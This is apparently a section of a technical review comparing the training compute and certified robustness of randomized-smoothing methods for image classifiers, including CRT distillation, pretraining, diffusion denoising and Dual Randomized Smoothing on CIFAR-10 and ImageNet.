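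| Network | Gaussian augmentation: ACR | Hours | SmoothMix: ACR | Hours | CRT: ACR | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 0.474 | 4.55 | 0.516 | 45.21 | 0.558 | 4.80 |
| DLA | 0.521 | 3.08 | 0.551 | 35.60 | 0.554 | 3.46 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 0.487 | 3.05 | 0.538 | 15.39 | 0.564 | 3.44 |

Together the three students took 11.70 hours to train, 88% less than the 96.21 hours for SmoothMix. They took only 10% longer than Gaussian augmentation and had a much higher ACR.

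Some of CRT's lead over SmoothMix comes from its longer schedule of 200 epochs. When SmoothMix was also trained for 200 epochs, its ACR rose to 0.528, 0.559 and 0.547 on the three networks. CRT stayed ahead on ResNeXt-29 and RegNetX-200MF but fell slightly behind on DLA. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the students' ACR was between 0.728 and 0.743, within 0.02 of their teachers'. Each noise level needed its own teacher.

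The 88% saving excludes the 18.98 hours spent training the teacher, a ResNet-110. Including them raises CRT's total to 30.68 hours and lowers the saving to 68%, so CRT is about three times as fast as SmoothMix instead of eight. For someone who also wants to deploy the ResNet-110, training all the networks with SmoothMix would take 115.19 hours, and the saving is 73%. With only one student, whether CRT saves time depends on the student's network. Training the teacher and a ResNeXt-29 student takes 23.78 hours, about half as long as training the ResNeXt-29 with SmoothMix. Training the teacher and a RegNetX-200MF student takes 22.42 hours, seven hours longer than SmoothMix.

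Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that the teacher's training time becomes negligible once the teacher has served many generations of networks. To test this, they trained each student on the previous one, so only the first teacher needed SmoothMix. The ACR was 0.558 for ResNeXt-29, 0.570 for DLA and 0.559 for RegNetX-200MF, with no sign of decline along the chain.

SmoothMix is slow to train, and CRT's time saving mostly disappears when it is compared with consistency regularization, which takes about 1.9 times as long as Gaussian augmentation. If that ratio holds for these networks, training all three directly with consistency regularization would take about 20 hours. Training a ResNet-110 teacher that way would take about 9 hours, and the three CRT runs would bring the total to 21 hours. The students of such a teacher were more robust, however, with ACRs of 0.557, 0.565 and 0.558, compared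 with 0.528, 0.547 and 0.534 for direct training with consistency regularization.

CRT also improved a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of through convolutional layers. The transformer had an ACR of 0.416 when trained directly with consistency regularization at σ = 0.25. As the student of a ResNet-110 trained with consistency regularization, it reached 0.515, still below the teacher's 0.552, so a student can fall short of its teacher if its design suits the dataset poorly.

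### Training a small teacher first

When no robust teacher exists, CRT can still save time if the teacher is a smaller network. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with SmoothMix and used it to teach a ResNet-110. Together, the two runs took 10.07 hours, compared with 18.98 hours for training the ResNet-110 directly with SmoothMix. The student's ACR was 0.540, compared with 0.550 for direct training and 0.522 for the teacher.

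Teachers with different ACRs can produce students with similar ACRs. A SmoothAdv teacher with an ACR of 0.531 produced a student with 0.519, while a MACER teacher with 0.507 produced one with 0.528. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

A small teacher works on CIFAR-10 partly because depth adds little robustness there, as Jeong and Shin's comparison of 20 and 110 layers showed.

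### The limit on ImageNet

On ImageNet, larger networks are much more robust than smaller ones, and CRT students did not make up the difference. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 teachers at σ = 0.5 with three methods and transferred their robustness to ResNet-50 students. They also tried one pair with a ResNet-50 teacher and a larger student, a RegNetX-4.0G:

| Teacher's training method | Teacher and student | Teacher ACR | Student ACR | Student's network trained directly | Shortfall |
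|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 | 17% |
| MACER | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 | 12% |
| SmoothMix | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 | 17% |
| SmoothMix | ResNet-50, RegNetX-4.0G | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.877 | 10% |

They conclude that CRT remains effective on ImageNet because every student matched its teacher. But these students were only as robust as a ResNet-18, and someone who trains a ResNet-50 wants the robustness of that larger model. Even the SmoothAdv student's ACR of 0.684 is below the roughly 0.72 that Zhai and colleagues' results imply for a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian augmentation, which needs no teacher. The two figures come from different teams, each testing 500 images, so the exact gap is uncertain.

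The possible saving is also smaller on ImageNet. The SmoothAdv models in this comparison used one attack step and one noise sample, which takes 2 passes per image. The SmoothMix models took 3. CRT takes a little over one pass, so it could be at most two to three times as fast, before counting the teacher.

### Pretraining on more images

Pretraining reuses a network's weights instead of its outputs. Salman and colleagues pretrained ResNet-110 networks for 150 epochs on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, using SmoothAdv with two attack steps and one noise sample. They then replaced the final layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with a new one for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and fine-tuned the networks by training all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with SmoothAdv.

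Pretraining raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25, from 58% to 62% at radius 0.5, and from 48% to 52% at radius 0.75. At larger radii the gain was at most one point. The additional images probably account for much of the improvement. Salman and colleagues got nearly the same results without pretraining by adding 500,000 unlabeled images and labeling them with an ordinary network. Combining the two approaches gave almost no further gain.

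For a single network, pretraining does not save compute. Pretraining on 1.28 million images for 150 epochs, with 3 passes per image, takes about 577 million passes, or roughly 100 hours at the speed measured on a P100. Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the largest SmoothAdv setting takes 660 million passes. Fine-tuning at that setting takes 132 million, for a total of 709 million with pretraining.

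Pretraining reduces computation when one pretrained network is fine-tuned many times. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned with five step counts and four numbers of noise samples. For one noise level and one attack radius, training all 20 combinations from scratch would take about 3.9 billion passes, while pretraining once and fine-tuning 20 times takes about 1.4 billion. They pretrained 16 networks, however, one for each pair of noise level and attack radius. A practitioner who needs only one CIFAR-10 network would save nothing unless someone else had published the pretrained weights.

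### Removing the noise before classification

A pretrained denoiser can make noise training unnecessary, because the classifier then receives nearly clean images. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier, so the guarantee of randomized smoothing still applies. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, and applied it in a single step. Neither the denoiser nor the classifier needed further training, but the denoised images still differ from clean ones, and the difference grows with σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* measured this effect and compared ways of adapting the classifier, since retraining the diffusion model would take much more compute. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.2% for the pretrained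 classifier, 57.0% after fine-tuning on denoised images, and 62.8% when each fine-tuning step first changed the noise to make the denoised image harder to classify. The paper used one attack step to change the noise because more steps lengthen training considerably. On 100 ImageNet images, the same three approaches certified 62%, 68% and 74% at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore remains worthwhile, but it adapts an existing classifier and does not require training a new one on noisy images.

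Lin and colleagues claim that their analytic certification method needs neither noise training nor a denoiser. If the result holds up, any trained network could receive a useful certificate without further training. Their reported speedups, up to 494-fold on small devices, are for certification, not training.

### The training bill of Dual Randomized Smoothing

Reusing pretrained models does not always make training cheap. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, combines its noise-level network with a pretrained diffusion denoiser and a pretrained classifier. The method certifies both the chosen noise level and the classification, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two. The table gives the training cost in GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards. For ImageNet, it multiplies the number of GPUs by the hours they ran:

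| Component | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best noise level for each training image | 6.0 | 128 × 42.2 ≈ 5,402 |
| Training the network that picks noise levels | 2.5 | 8 × 63 = 504 |
| Picking noise levels for the images used in fine-tuning | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuning the classifier | 1.0 | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 |
| Total | 19.5 | about 5,920 |

The CIFAR-10 total counts the first two components twice because the ETH Zürich researchers trained a second noise-level network after fine-tuning the classifier. They skipped this step on ImageNet because of the compute it required. Their figure of about 115.8 hours for the ImageNet pipeline adds up elapsed times on as many as 128 GPUs. The total in GPU-hours is about fifty times larger, assuming that picking the noise levels took one GPU.

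Finding the best noise level for each training image accounts for 91% of the ImageNet compute. The program runs 100 noisy copies of the image through the denoiser and classifier at each candidate level, estimates the certified radius, and picks the level with the largest radius. CIFAR-10 has three candidate levels and ImageNet two. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies takes 14.07 seconds, so running 300 copies of each of the 50,000 training images should take 5.9 hours, close to the reported 6.0.

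The network that picks the noise levels is a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Both start from random weights and train with the consistency loss on two noisy copies per image, for 90 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet. The target for each image assigns higher probabilities to noise levels with larger certified radii, so choosing a level with a slightly smaller radius than the best one is penalized less than choosing a level that certifies nothing.

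Training the ResNet-50 for nine epochs took 504 GPU-hours, more than it normally would. The noisy copies first have to go through the denoiser, which has 552 million weights on ImageNet. The search for noise levels and the ResNet-50 training both take about 0.08 GPU-seconds per noisy copy, which suggests that the denoiser accounts for most of the time in each.

Fine-tuning the classifier takes very little compute by comparison. On CIFAR-10, it runs for 15 epochs with cross-entropy on denoised images, using the noise level picked for each image. On ImageNet, it runs for one epoch on 2% of the training images, about 26,000.

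Much of the remaining compute may be avoidable. On CIFAR-10, training the noise-level network on a random fifth of the images, or using a ResNet-20 instead of a ResNet-110, changed the certified accuracy very little. If the smaller training set worked equally well on ImageNet, the total would fall to about 1,200 GPU-hours. Finding the best noise levels with 10,000 noisy copies per image, the number used in the final certification, would have taken 100 times as much compute with almost no benefit.

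After fine-tuning, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise level to each image. A single ResNet-110 trained from scratch with consistency regularization at σ = 0.5 certifies 50.6% at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy is lower (64.3% compared with 70.5%). The 19.5 GPU-hours also exclude the training of the CIFAR-10 denoiser (50 million weights) and classifier (87 million weights), both taken from earlier work.
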